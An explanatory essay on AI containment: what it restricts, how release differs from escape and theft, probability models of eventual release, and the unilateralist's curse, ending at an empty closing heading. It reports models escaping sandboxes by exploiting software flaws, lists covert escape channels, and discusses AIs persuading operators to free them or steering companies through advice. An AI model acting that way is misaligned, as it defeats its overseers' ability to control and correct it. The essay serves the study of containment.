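# Will Someone Eventually Release a Contained AI?

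## What a contained AI is, and what counts as releasing it

AI containment means running an AI system behind barriers that limit what it can do to the outside world. Older writing calls it boxing or confinement. Some barriers are technical, such as keeping the system on a computer with no internet connection, and others are rules about who may use the system and what they may do with its answers. The developers who train a system and decide who gets to use it usually contain it because they do not yet know what it will do. They may want to test it for dangerous abilities, or suspect that it has picked up goals they never intended.

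A common objection is that containment cannot last, because many people and companies will be able to free a contained AI and eventually one of them will. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "free" means, since an AI system rarely goes from contained to released in one step.

### What containment restricts

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists engineering requirements for a container for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with at least the breadth of human ability. The container should block every channel in or out that the developers did not intend. Besides using the internet, a program might signal through the radio interference its hardware gives off, read deleted files from the free space on a disk, or store information that survives from one test to the next. The system should have no control over its own logs, so that a programmer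 who inspects it sees the computation that actually ran. The container also needs tripwires, which are automatic checks that shut the system down when something looks wrong, and a way to return the hardware to a clean state afterwards.

Current practice is a looser version of this. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, runs many of its tests in "sandboxes", which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. The sandbox carries out a model's commands, such as editing a slide deck, and limits what code the model can run and whether the results affect anything outside it. For some tasks, OpenAI also turns off internet access.

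A developer can withhold tools as well, such as the ability to run code or send email. It can restrict the outputs, even to a few multiple-choice answers. It can limit who talks to the system, since a clever enough AI might persuade somebody to help it. The developer also has to guard the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run a copy outside the barriers around the original.

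All of these restrictions make the AI less useful. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, describes the extreme case. The computers are buried in a dozen metres of concrete and nobody is allowed near them. That AI is safe but useless. People build these systems to get cures and inventions, and asking for an invention already gives the AI a very broad way to affect the world.

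Babcock and colleagues sorted containment by how much it interferes with the work. Light containment is about as much trouble as adopting a software library, medium containment noticeably compromises performance or convenience, and heavy containment, such as allowing only multiple-choice answers, severely hampers the work. In a follow-up, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy worried about containers so awkward that a researcher ends up disabling something essential to get work done. So any contained AI that somebody bothers to run has some channel to the outside, and keeping it contained means keeping that channel from widening.

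### Release, escape and theft

A release is a human act or omission that removes some or all of the restrictions on a system or a copy of it. An executive who approves a product launch releases a system, and so does an engineer who opens a network connection to run a test and forgets to close it. In an escape, the system gets past its restrictions by its own actions, without a human deciding to free it. OpenAI's models escaped in 2026 when they exploited software flaws to get out of their sandboxes.

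Persuasion is hard to classify, because an AI might talk one of its operators (the people who run, test or guard it from the inside) into letting it out. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) groups this with technical weaknesses as a means of escape. That makes sense for studying what the AI is capable of, but for predicting what the people able to release it will do, persuasion belongs with release, because a person still had to make the decision, however bad the reasons.

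Theft is a third case. California's SB 53 (2025), the state's law on the most powerful AI models, lists exfiltration of weights and loss of control as separate critical safety incidents when either causes death or injury. An intelligence service that steals the weights and runs them in its own sealed data centre has not released the system, though it is now able to. A thief who posts the weights online has released it.

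Most of the early writing on containment was about escape. On whether a sufficiently intelligent AI would find its way out, Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) cites David Chalmers and *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012). One idea from that period was a simulated world from which nothing could leak, but this fails as soon as anyone looks in, because observing the world lets information out. Armstrong and colleagues studied an "Oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions, and judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be potentially dangerous. Babcock and colleagues (2017) reported that every major sandboxing product they examined had had critical flaws discovered within the previous two years. They saw containment as a way to test an AI while building something safer, not as a permanent solution. Their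 paper has one sentence on the chance that someone releases an AI on purpose, which mentions an employee with ideological reasons, and it also notes that the action that frees an AI can look as harmless as plugging something in. Sotala discusses voluntary release at much greater length.

### Degrees of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to an AI system: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface (an API), downloadable, and fully open. Almost all of these levels concern access by outsiders. Much can happen to a contained system before any outsider uses it, so the table below starts with steps that come before outside access.

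| Degree of release | What changes | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| More staff | People beyond the original test team can use the system | Yes, by closing accounts |
| Internal deployment | The system does real work inside the company | Yes, though its work stays behind |
| Selected customers | Named outsiders use it on the developer's servers | Yes |
| Public product | Anyone with an account can use it | Yes, at a higher price in lost business |
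| Tools and internet | The system can act on other computers | The connection, yes; past actions, often not |
| Published weights | Anyone can download and run a copy | No |

The rows are not in strict order of containment, because who may use a system and what the system may touch are separate matters. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. An internal system may also have permission to change experimental code or launch training runs, which no public chatbot has. A secret model with free access to the company's servers is therefore in one sense less contained than a chatbot with millions of users. Stix and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect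 developers to use the most advanced future systems internally first, so containment is likely to loosen there first.

Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party, unless the purpose is mainly development or evaluation. A company can therefore extend access to its whole staff and to outside testers without legally deploying the model, though large developers must still assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and send the state regular summaries. By the definition above, each of those extensions is a partial release if it loosens a restriction.

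A developer's ability to take back a model depends mainly on where the weights are. *Structured access* means offering a model only through an interface the developer controls. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), this lets the developer enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few selected users so that the developer can update or retire every running instance if a problem turns up.

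The developer loses this control once someone else has a copy of the weights. Solaiman considers approval lists for downloads unreliable, because an approved researcher can send the file to a colleague who isn't approved. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, first hosted and later downloadable, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared. Models whose weights are public are called open-weight models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that nobody can recall their weights.

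Deployment is only partly reversible, even on the developer's own servers. Switching a model off prevents further use but doesn't undo what it has already done. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, that AI generated roughly 90% of the company's internal code. Withdrawing a model would not remove the code it wrote or any later models it helped design.

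### Three hard cases

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which its Claude models reached the internet from environments that everyone involved believed to be sealed (Anthropic later found a fourth incident). Under these definitions, the incidents were accidental releases rather than escapes. Nobody had decided to let the models out, but people had mistakenly left internet access open through a misconfiguration, and Claude did not break through a barrier to get online.

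Intent separates deliberate releases from accidental ones, but it does not separate release from escape. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a British government test in which the testers gave Claude internet access, which is also a partial release, and a deliberate one. An escape can become a release over time. If people learn that a system has found a hole in its containment and they leave the hole open, they are releasing it by omission.

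A contained AI can also achieve its aims without being let out. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice, through whom its developers hope to obtain miraculous new technology. To build it, Alice has to do many things she does not fully understand. They argue that Alice's arms and legs then serve as the AI's. The argument does not require the AI to trick her, because she has to follow instructions she cannot check to build the technology.

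In Sotala's version, an AI officially only advises a corporation, but its advice has never been wrong, and no manager wants to risk a job by going against it. Managers may also lack the time or confidence to check the advice, and following it protects them from blame if things go badly. Sotala calls this "confined but effectively in control" and treats it as separate from both escape and voluntary release.

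Failing to check a contained AI's advice sometimes counts as releasing it. If the containment plan included a human check on the advice and the humans stopped checking, they removed a restriction by omission. That is a release even if nobody changed the AI's physical connections. If the plan never included a check that the humans were able to carry out, there was no restriction to remove, and the AI was poorly contained from the start.

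Yudkowsky and Soares go further and conclude that allowing an AI enough influence to be useful gives up the safety of containment. That seems too strong as a general rule. Some outputs are safe to use without understanding them, because checking them is a separate and easier task. For example, a computer can verify a formal mathematical proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. Their argument is much stronger for a new drug or a business strategy, where the only full test is to try it, and those are closer to what developers hope to sell.

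Finally, suppose one developer keeps its AI contained, but a rival builds an equally capable system and lets it operate freely. Sotala raised this case in 2016 as a limit on what researchers can achieve by being careful. Strictly, nobody has released the first AI, because the rival's system is not a copy of it, and if the rival never contained its own system, there has been no release at all. The consequences for the world may still be much the same as if a contained AI had been released.

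This means that "someone will eventually release it" can be a claim about one particular system or about a level of capability, and the second is much easier to defend. Evidence that a company guards its weights well weakens the first claim but has little bearing on the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent benchmarks. The gap has been smaller on some dangerous skills. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI found the model only 1.2 percentage points behind its best closed model on a test of hands-on knowledge relevant to biological weapons. If gaps like these persist, a developer that holds a system back may have less than a year before anyone can download something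 comparable for free. However, the open-weight models in these comparisons are ones that their developers were willing to publish, so the gaps don't show whether an open-weight developer would release a system it believed to be dangerous.

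## The argument, premise by premise

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) made part of the argument long before researchers were writing papers about containment. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that a law against building superhuman machines would only ensure that "someone else will get them first". He also considered building rules of conduct into the machine, but expected that any rules strict enough to be safe would leave it clearly less able than a machine without them, so human competition would favour the more dangerous version. He makes this point about competition only in brackets, and spends longer on a different worry, that a mind running a million times faster than its guards would sooner or later give them "helpful advice" that happened to set it free.

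### Why someone might release an AI on purpose

Sotala's 2016 blog post, which draws on an earlier paper with Roman Yampolskiy, is the fullest early statement of the argument. Sotala points out that one group's caution may not help much if another group sets its own AI free. Containment only works if the people who build an AI want to keep it contained, and the post lists four reasons why they might not.

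The first is money. A business may run better and more cheaply with a capable AI in charge, and a business that refuses may lose out to competitors that don't. Sotala expected this pressure to start while AI systems were still narrow and to grow as they became more general, so a company might never make a single decision to release its AI. Established companies might hold back because they have a lot to lose if an AI malfunctions, but that gives startups an opening. Armed forces face a similar pressure. Sotala cites missile-defence systems that give a human operator only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

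Sotala's example of a company taking this sort of risk is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software glitch. Knight was risking its own money, whereas most of the damage from a dangerous AI would fall on other people, so an AI company would have less reason to be careful than Knight had. But the glitch was a surprise, so Knight's loss doesn't show that a firm would go ahead despite clear evidence of danger.

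Someone might also release an AI for ethical reasons. Some philosophers take seriously the idea that machines could have moral rights, and not everyone will think it acceptable to confine one. Sotala adds that even a designer who knew that an AI could not suffer might come to see it as something like a child and feel that it deserved to act for itself.

People might also release an AI because they are confident that it is safe. They may think it too weak to be a threat, or believe that they have succeeded in giving it human values. Sotala wrote in 2016 that AI research involved no confinement safeguards, because researchers reasonably believed that their systems were nowhere near general intelligence. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic now take the possibility of danger seriously enough to test models in sandboxes, but they still have to judge when a particular model is safe enough.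 The more people who make that judgment separately and can act on it alone, the more likely one of them is to get it wrong (the unilateralist's curse). The people who release an AI may also be right that it is safe, in which case the release does no harm.

The last motive on the 2016 list is desperation, which Sotala takes from James Miller. Someone who is dying, or whose side is losing a war, might free an AI they know is dangerous. If they care mainly about their own survival, even a small chance that the AI saves them is better than near-certain death. Few people will be in charge of a powerful AI while close to death, but anyone who keeps their access long enough will reach that position through old age. Better safety research also does little to weaken this motive.

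In a 2018 summary of a longer book chapter, Sotala added criminal and terrorist reasons. Sotala also explained that the list matters more than any one item on it because the paths to disaster have the form "A or B or C", so blocking one leaves the others open. If each of five motives gave a developer a 0.2% chance of releasing its AI in a given year, the combined chance would be about 1%. Eliminating the profit motive would only lower that to 0.8%.

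Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger claim about competition. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* they argue that if one company kept its AI too constrained to act, a different AI, built by "a more reckless actor", would control the future. Nobody has to release the cautious company's AI, so the claim is about a level of capability rather than a particular system. Unlike Sotala's claim, it also requires that the reckless actor's AI become powerful enough to control the future and that the cautious company be unable to stop it, even with a similar AI of its own to consult.

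As evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI companies work hard to connect their systems to the internet, and that smaller actors attach each new AI to every tool they can. This is good evidence about how people treat AIs they consider fairly harmless, but weaker evidence about what the same people would do with an AI they believed could kill them.

### Was the argument neglected?

In a January 2018 comment on *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk*, a blog post that recommends technical work over political work to reduce existential risk, Sotala objected that people who look only at technical problems may not notice when a social problem makes their solution unworkable. For example, researchers might build an AI that wants to stay in its box, but this would be useless if other people had reasons to let theirs out.

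Another commenter replied that everyone who had done useful work on question-answering AIs already knew this, and was thinking about what one group could do with the only such AI for six months or so. Sotala answered that the papers didn't reflect this, and named four from 2010 to 2016, including those by Armstrong and colleagues and by Babcock and colleagues. They discussed only whether containment was feasible, which left the impression that successful containment would be enough. In popular discussions, too, the standard objection was that nobody can box an AI smarter than themselves, which tended to lead to arguments about whether intelligence is magic. Sotala found it frustrating that people relied on this objection when a much more compelling one was available.

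According to the other commenter, many researchers stayed silent because they thought a good outcome required one well-aligned project to get decisively ahead of everybody else, and saying so in public would sound too much like "trust us, you need to let us run the universe".

Sotala's complaint seems mostly fair. Babcock and colleagues did notice the competition in 2016, when they wrote that the measures proposed until then looked too burdensome for competitive AGI projects to adopt. But they treated it as a reason to design less burdensome containment. That would help with a company that wants to save money, but not with a designer who thinks the AI deserves its freedom or a government that is losing a war.

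### The six premises

Sotala lists reasons for release, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe a competitive outcome, but neither account states all six premises the conclusion needs. Here, a "holder of access" means anyone who can release a system, alone or with others.

1. There will be contained AIs that people are able to free.
2. The holders of access will be many.
3. Each holder has some chance of releasing an AI in any given year, and this chance does not fall quickly towards zero.
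4. The holders' choices are not all tied together, so restraint by one does not guarantee restraint by the rest.
5. Nothing ends the danger before a release happens.
6. One release is enough to cause the harm.

The premise that there will be contained AIs that people can free is easy to accept, since some already exist. The other premises depend on who holds the AIs, and people often confuse two versions of the argument that give different answers.

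In the version about developers, the holders are companies and governments, each with its own AI. Their number can grow as training gets cheaper and the methods spread. A careful developer has little influence over how careful the others are, and deleting its own system doesn't remove theirs. To end the danger, somebody would have to deal with every developer that has the relevant capability or might later gain it.

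In the version about operators, the holders are the engineers, testers and guards who work with a single system. The developer has much more control here, because it decides how many people get access, can dismiss anyone it doesn't trust, and can end the danger from that system by destroying every copy. The operators also work under the same rules and see the same test results, so their choices are likely to be more correlated than those of rival companies. Both differences make it harder to show that a release is inevitable for one well-guarded system than for a whole industry.

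The two versions are connected, because a developer's chance of releasing its AI includes the chance that one of its staff does so. If each of a hundred operators has a one in ten thousand chance per year of releasing the AI, the developer's chance is about 1% per year, before counting any decision by management. Profit and competition mostly affect management's decisions, while sympathy for the AI or personal desperation could lead a single operator to release it.

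### What "eventually" requires

Suppose there are ten holders, and each has a 1% chance of releasing an AI in any given year, independently of the others. The 1% is only an illustration, as are all the rates below. Nobody has measured the real ones. Each holder has a 99% chance of refraining for a year, so the chance that all ten refrain is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, and the chance of at least one release in the first year is 9.6%. The chance that all ten refrain every year for ten years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that somebody releases an AI within the decade.

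If each of n holders has a yearly chance p of releasing the AI, the chance of at least one release in T years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵀ. For a given p, this depends only on the number of holders multiplied by the number of years. If p is 1%, the chance reaches 63% after 100 holder-years, whether that is a hundred holders for one year or one holder for a hundred years. A release becomes more likely than not after about 69 holder-years, which is just under seven years for ten holders.

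The holders don't have to be equally careless. If nine of them each have a 0.1% chance per year and one has a 9% chance, the first-year total is 9.8%, almost the same as before. But almost all of the danger comes from one holder, and stopping that holder would bring the total below 1%. In that case, the number of holders matters mainly because a larger number makes it more likely that at least one is reckless.

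Suppose each holder's yearly chance of releasing the AI starts at 1% and halves every year, perhaps because security improves, instead of staying constant. The chances of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on add up to only 2% per holder, or 20% for all ten, however long one waits. The actual chance that a release ever happens is slightly lower, at about 18%, because simple addition counts cases with several releases more than once. Release is possible every year in this example but will probably never happen, so it is a mistake to argue that anything with some chance of happening every year must happen eventually.

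In general, whether a release is certain depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance of a release in a given year if there has been none before. If the hazard rates for successive years are h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, the chance of getting through all of them without a release is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)… As long as no single rate is 100%, this product shrinks to zero exactly when the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … grows without limit, and a release is then certain in the end. If the sum levels off, there is some chance that nobody ever releases the AI.

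If a hazard rate falls towards zero slowly enough, its sum still grows without limit. The table shows the chance of at least one release by ten independent holders under four assumptions.

| Each holder's chance per year | Within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Certain |
| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4%, … | 9.6% | 25% | 41% | Certain |
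| 1%, halving every year | 9.6% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 10%, halving every year | 65% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

"Certain in the end" and "likely before a given date" are different claims. If each holder's yearly chance of a release falls as 1%, 1/2%, 1/3% and so on, a release is certain, but it takes about 570 years to become more likely than not. If the chance starts at 10% and halves every year, a release is never certain, but there is a 65% chance of one in the first year. Someone planning for the next twenty years should worry much more about the second case. People who say that a release is inevitable usually want listeners to worry about the near future, but to support that worry they need an estimate of the early hazard rates, which inevitability alone doesn't provide.

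The number of holders can also change. If each developer's chance of releasing the AI halves every year while the number of developers doubles, the total hazard stays between 9% and 10% a year, and a release is again certain in the end. An answer to the version about developers therefore has to show that each developer's chance is falling faster than the number of developers is growing, not just that individual developers are becoming more careful.

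### When holders' choices are tied together

The calculation also assumed that the holders act independently. At the opposite extreme, all ten always make the same choice, and the chance of a release is the same as for a single holder, 1% in the first year and 9.6% over ten years. With ten holders at 1% each, the first-year chance must be between 1% and 10% however their choices are related, so assuming independence gives a result close to the worst case. But if the group faces a fresh 1% chance every year, release is still certain eventually. It becomes more likely than not after about 69 years, compared with seven years for ten independent holders.

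A lasting connection between holders makes more difference. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some law or shared norm permanently prevents any release, and a 50% chance that it fails and each of the ten holders has a 2% chance of releasing an AI each year. The average annual chance is still 1% per holder. The chance of a release in the first year is 9.1%, close to the 9.6% for independent holders. Over ten years, though, it is 43% instead of 63%, and it never goes above 50%.

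In this example, a quiet period is also evidence that the law or norm is holding. After ten years without a release, the chance that it is holding has risen from 50% to 88%, and the hazard rate for the eleventh year has fallen to about 2%. If everyone had known from the start that each holder's chance was a steady 1%, ten quiet years would just have been good luck, and the next year would be as dangerous as the first. So how reassuring a good record is depends on whether the holders' restraint has a common cause that will last.

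A common cause, such as a war or a rival's product launch, might also raise every developer's chance of releasing its AI in the same year. Their choices would then be closely correlated, but the average rate of release would be higher too, so the correlation would not be reassuring.

### What could end the danger, and whether one release is enough

The sum of the hazard rates stops growing if something ends the danger. If ten holders each have a 1% chance per year of releasing an AI, the chance of a release within six months is only about 5%, which is why some people defend containment as a temporary measure. The danger would also end if researchers learned to build AIs that are safe to release.

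Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, describe another possibility, AI enforcement, in which one or more AIs prevent others from becoming powerful enough to dominate the world. If the first AIs gain a lasting advantage over later ones, enforcement would depend on whether their designers built them to do it. But enforcement probably wouldn't keep every AI contained. An AI needs a good deal of freedom to act to stop other people's AIs, so its developer would probably have to release it first.

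Whether one release is enough depends on the harm in question. Barrett and Baum use a fault tree, a type of diagram that engineers use to work out which combinations of failures could cause an accident at, say, a nuclear power plant. The accident here is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, and their tree has six conditions that must all hold:

- It is possible for an AI to improve itself until it becomes superintelligent.
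- Somebody builds an AI that can start this process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals.

A release bears most directly on containment, but it doesn't prove that containment has failed. Barrett and Baum count containment as having failed only when the AI is powerful enough to dominate the world. If somebody freed an AI but other people or other AIs kept it from becoming that powerful, containment in their sense would have held.

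The six conditions are not independent hurdles. A developer that releases its AI early to beat a rival, for example, has probably also spent less time making the AI's goals safe. The most likely releases may therefore be more dangerous than average. Barrett and Baum didn't assign probabilities to the conditions, because they considered many of them too uncertain to quantify without much more research.

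Suppose only one release in ten leads to a catastrophe. With ten independent holders, each with a 1% chance of releasing an AI per year, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is then 9.5%, compared with 63% for a release of any kind. It takes about 69 years for a catastrophe to become more likely than not. If the rates stayed the same, a catastrophe would still be certain eventually, since a harmless release doesn't prevent a harmful one later. But the rates would probably change. A release that did limited damage might frighten the other holders into being more careful, while a series of harmless releases would make them less careful.

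An AI could also do enormous harm without dominating the world. An AI has what Sotala calls a "major strategic advantage" if it is powerful enough to threaten a global catastrophe, meaning ten million deaths or more. Such an AI needn't be superintelligent. It might only be very good at one dangerous thing, such as biological or cyber warfare. This makes it easier to believe that one release could be enough, although humanity could survive a catastrophe of this kind.

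In another of Sotala's scenarios, the harm builds up over many partial releases. Companies, governments and individuals hand over one task after another to AIs, despite knowing the risk, because the AIs are profitable and good at the work. Eventually people depend on the AIs, which are making all the decisions. People could easily have reversed any one of these steps at the time. The premise that one release is enough is false here, and the calculation for a first release does little to predict when the harm arrives. The harm depends on how many partial releases there have been and whether people rely on the AIs too heavily to undo them.

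## When many well-meaning people can each release the system

Confidence that an AI is safe is the motive on Sotala's list most likely to lead careful and decent people to release it. Suppose several people can each release an AI, and each honestly asks whether doing so would do more good than harm. The AI gets out even if only the most optimistic of them decides that it would.

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, brought in a dozen or two European rabbits. Australia had almost no wild rabbits then, though many people could have introduced them. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give this as an example of the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take some step alone,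 and each acts on their own judgment of whether it would be good, somebody will take it more often than is best, even if all of them care only about the common good.

### How honest mistakes add up

Suppose N people can each release an AI. Releasing it has a true value V, which is negative if release would do more harm than good. Nobody knows V, so each person estimates it and releases the AI if their estimate is above zero. Each estimate equals V plus a random error. The errors are independent and average zero, so nobody is biased towards release.

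If V is negative, a person keeps the AI contained as long as their error is smaller than −V, since a larger error would make the harmful release look beneficial. If this has probability F(−V), all N people keep the AI contained with probability F(−V)ᴺ, so the chance of a harmful release is 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If V is −1, the harm is about as large as a typical error in judging it, and a single person has a 16% chance of releasing the AI by mistake. The chance rises to 49.9% with four people and 57.8% with five. (Bostrom and colleagues say it passes 50% at four people, which is very slightly too early.) Fewer people misjudge a more obvious danger, but a large group still has a good chance of including someone who does.

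| People able to release the AI | Chance of release if V = −1 | Chance of release if V = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 36.9% |

The group is biased towards release even if no member is, because the person with the highest estimate of release's value decides, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. Economists call this effect the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value and so pays too much.

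An earlier draft of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), has a proof that the chance of a harmful release approaches certainty as N grows. The exception is when people's errors in judging the harm have a limit and the harm exceeds it. If an AI were so plainly dangerous that nobody could mistake it for safe, adding more people would not raise the chance of release.

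Someone who has studied the evidence and judged an AI unsafe will probably say the same next year, so the chance of an honest mistake isn't a steady 1% per holder each year. If nobody on a team of five releases the AI at first, honest error poses little further danger until somebody sees new evidence or is replaced by a new member, who makes a fresh judgment. If V is −1 and 20 people serve on the team over the years, the chance that at least one of them wrongly judges the AI safe enough to release is 97%, the same as if all 20 had served at once. The risk of honest error therefore depends more on how many people ever get the power to release the AI than on how many years it spends in containment.

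### What the people involved can do

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They discuss three ways to do this.

One option is to share evidence and talk it over. This is often worth trying, but the people who could release an AI may not know who the others are, and the evidence may be dangerous to share. People also often still disagree after reading the same material.

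Each person can also set a stricter threshold. Sensible bidders at an auction bid less than they think the item is worth, because if theirs is the highest bid, they have probably overestimated its value. Similarly, someone considering releasing an AI can ask how good the release would probably be if everyone else's estimate were lower. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for initiatives whose true values are themselves normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, they should go ahead on any positive estimate. If two people can act, each should do so only on an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, only on one above 1. These figures assume that everyone knows the distributions of true values and errors, that the errors are independent, and that the others are using the same threshold.

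If V is −1, a threshold of 1 cuts the chance that one of four people releases the AI from 49.9% to 8.8%. If V is +1, and a release would therefore be good, the threshold lowers that chance only from 99.9% to 94%. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do this calculation in practice, since real decisions rarely come with a single number for their value. But even a rough version would help, such as refusing to release an AI on a marginally favourable judgment.

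The third way is for people to keep thinking for themselves but defer to the group when they act. Almost any rule for choosing a decision-maker would lift the curse. If only the tallest person may decide, for example, the group is no more likely to err towards release than one person is, because tall people aren't especially optimistic. More realistically, people can follow existing laws, hold a vote, or act only if they believe most of the others would agree. In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar the following February, which produced guidelines for resuming the research.

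Voting raises the problem of who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people cannot take a step only because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the means. Excluding these people could badly bias decisions about AI, because a vote among the companies able to release a very capable system would leave out everyone who had thought it too dangerous to build one.

### What a rational person would infer from other people's restraint

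The blog post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* accepts the formula but objects that it describes irrational people. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each of 15 people gets a private indication of which it is, perhaps from their own tests, that is right 75% of the time. They can't talk to each other, they all decide at once, and they consider releasing a dangerous AI exactly as bad as holding back a safe one.

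If all 15 people follow their own readings, a dangerous AI has a 98.7% chance of getting out. But suppose one person's reading indicates that the AI is safe. Her choice matters only if the other 14 all hold back, and if they are following their readings, all 14 readings must have indicated danger. With one reading in favour and 14 against, the chance that the AI is safe is about one in 1.6 million, so she should hold back too. Rational people would therefore not all follow their own readings.

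But if nobody ever releases an AI, she learns nothing about the others' readings from their restraint. Based on her own reading, the AI still has a 75% chance of being safe, so she should release it, and the reasoning starts again. The cycle ends only if people sometimes act at random. In the stable outcome, each person with a favourable reading has about a 15% chance of releasing the AI.

At that rate, each person holds back 96.4% of the time if the AI is dangerous and 89.1% of the time if it is safe. All 14 people holding back is therefore (0.964/0.891)¹⁴, or about 3, times as likely if the AI is dangerous. A favourable reading that is right 75% of the time is 3 times as likely if the AI is safe. The two cancel out, so she has no reason to prefer either choice and can rationally choose at random.

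If the AI is dangerous, each of the 15 people has a 25% chance of a misleading reading and then a 15% chance of acting on it, so the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 43%. Each person acts less often in a larger group. In a group of 1,000, a person with a favourable reading would release the AI only 0.2% of the time. If each reading is right with probability p, the chance of a wrongful release tends to 1 − ((1 − p)/p)^((1 − p)/(2p − 1)) as the group grows, which is 42% for p = 75%. If people simply follow their readings, it tends to 100%.

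The mathematics comes from a study of juries that must be unanimous to convict, *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998). A juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, so rational jurors may vote against their own impression of the evidence. *Convicting the Innocent* showed that a larger jury may then be more likely to convict an innocent person.

Still, 43% is a poor result for 15 rational people who all want the same thing. Other ways of deciding do better with the same readings:

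| How the 15 people decide | Chance of releasing a dangerous AI | Chance of holding back a safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own reading | 98.7% | Almost zero |
| Each acts at random as described | 43% | 18% |
| One person decides for everyone | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Averaged over safe and dangerous AIs, the people who act at random make the wrong choice about 30% of the time, while any one of them deciding alone would be wrong 25% of the time. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, proved that when identical people cannot communicate, none of them can improve on the best strategy they can all share by changing course alone. But Armstrong thought they could plausibly do better if somebody assigned them different roles, which is what happens when one person decides for everyone. A majority vote does much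 better still because it uses all 15 readings.

The 42% limit for large groups also depends on treating the two mistakes as equally bad, which few people would do for a dangerous AI. Suppose a wrongful release is nine times as bad as holding back a safe AI. A person then needs to be at least 90% confident that the AI is safe before releasing it, so people with 75% accurate readings would never release it. If the readings are 95% accurate, the chance of a wrongful release tends to about 4% as the number of people grows, but the group would also hold back a safe AI about 45% of the time. So a large number of well-meaning people doesn't by itself make a release likely, provided that they understand their situation and care enough about the downside.

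### Do people reason this way?

Experiments only partly support the theory. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli and colleagues tested groups of three and six people and found that many voted to convict against their private information when the verdict had to be unanimous. The theory explained individual votes well but group verdicts less well.

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) studied the curse in eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, doctors and elected policymakers. Participants usually acted too often. They tended to go ahead when their own information made acting look only slightly better than not acting, even though others might know more.

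In one of the experiments, a group had to open one of two boxes, one of which held a reward. The group opened box A unless at least one member insisted on box B. Each member got a private clue and decided how reliable it had to be before they would insist. Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, simulated this game on a computer with formulas fitted to the participants' behaviour. In a group of three playing for one cent, the simulated players require a clue to be at least 76% reliable, on average, before they insist on box B, close to the ideal of 75%. In a group of 100, the ideal rises to 98%, but the players' average rises only to 78%. Raising the prize to a dollar increases the players' average by about four percentage points.

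Lewis and colleagues also found that people dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome and sometimes decline to act even when acting seems best. This reluctance weakened the curse by reducing excess unilateral action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. The operators of a closely guarded AI would be in that position, but thousands of people with copies of its weights would not, even if each of them meant well.

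### Is acting alone usually a bad thing?

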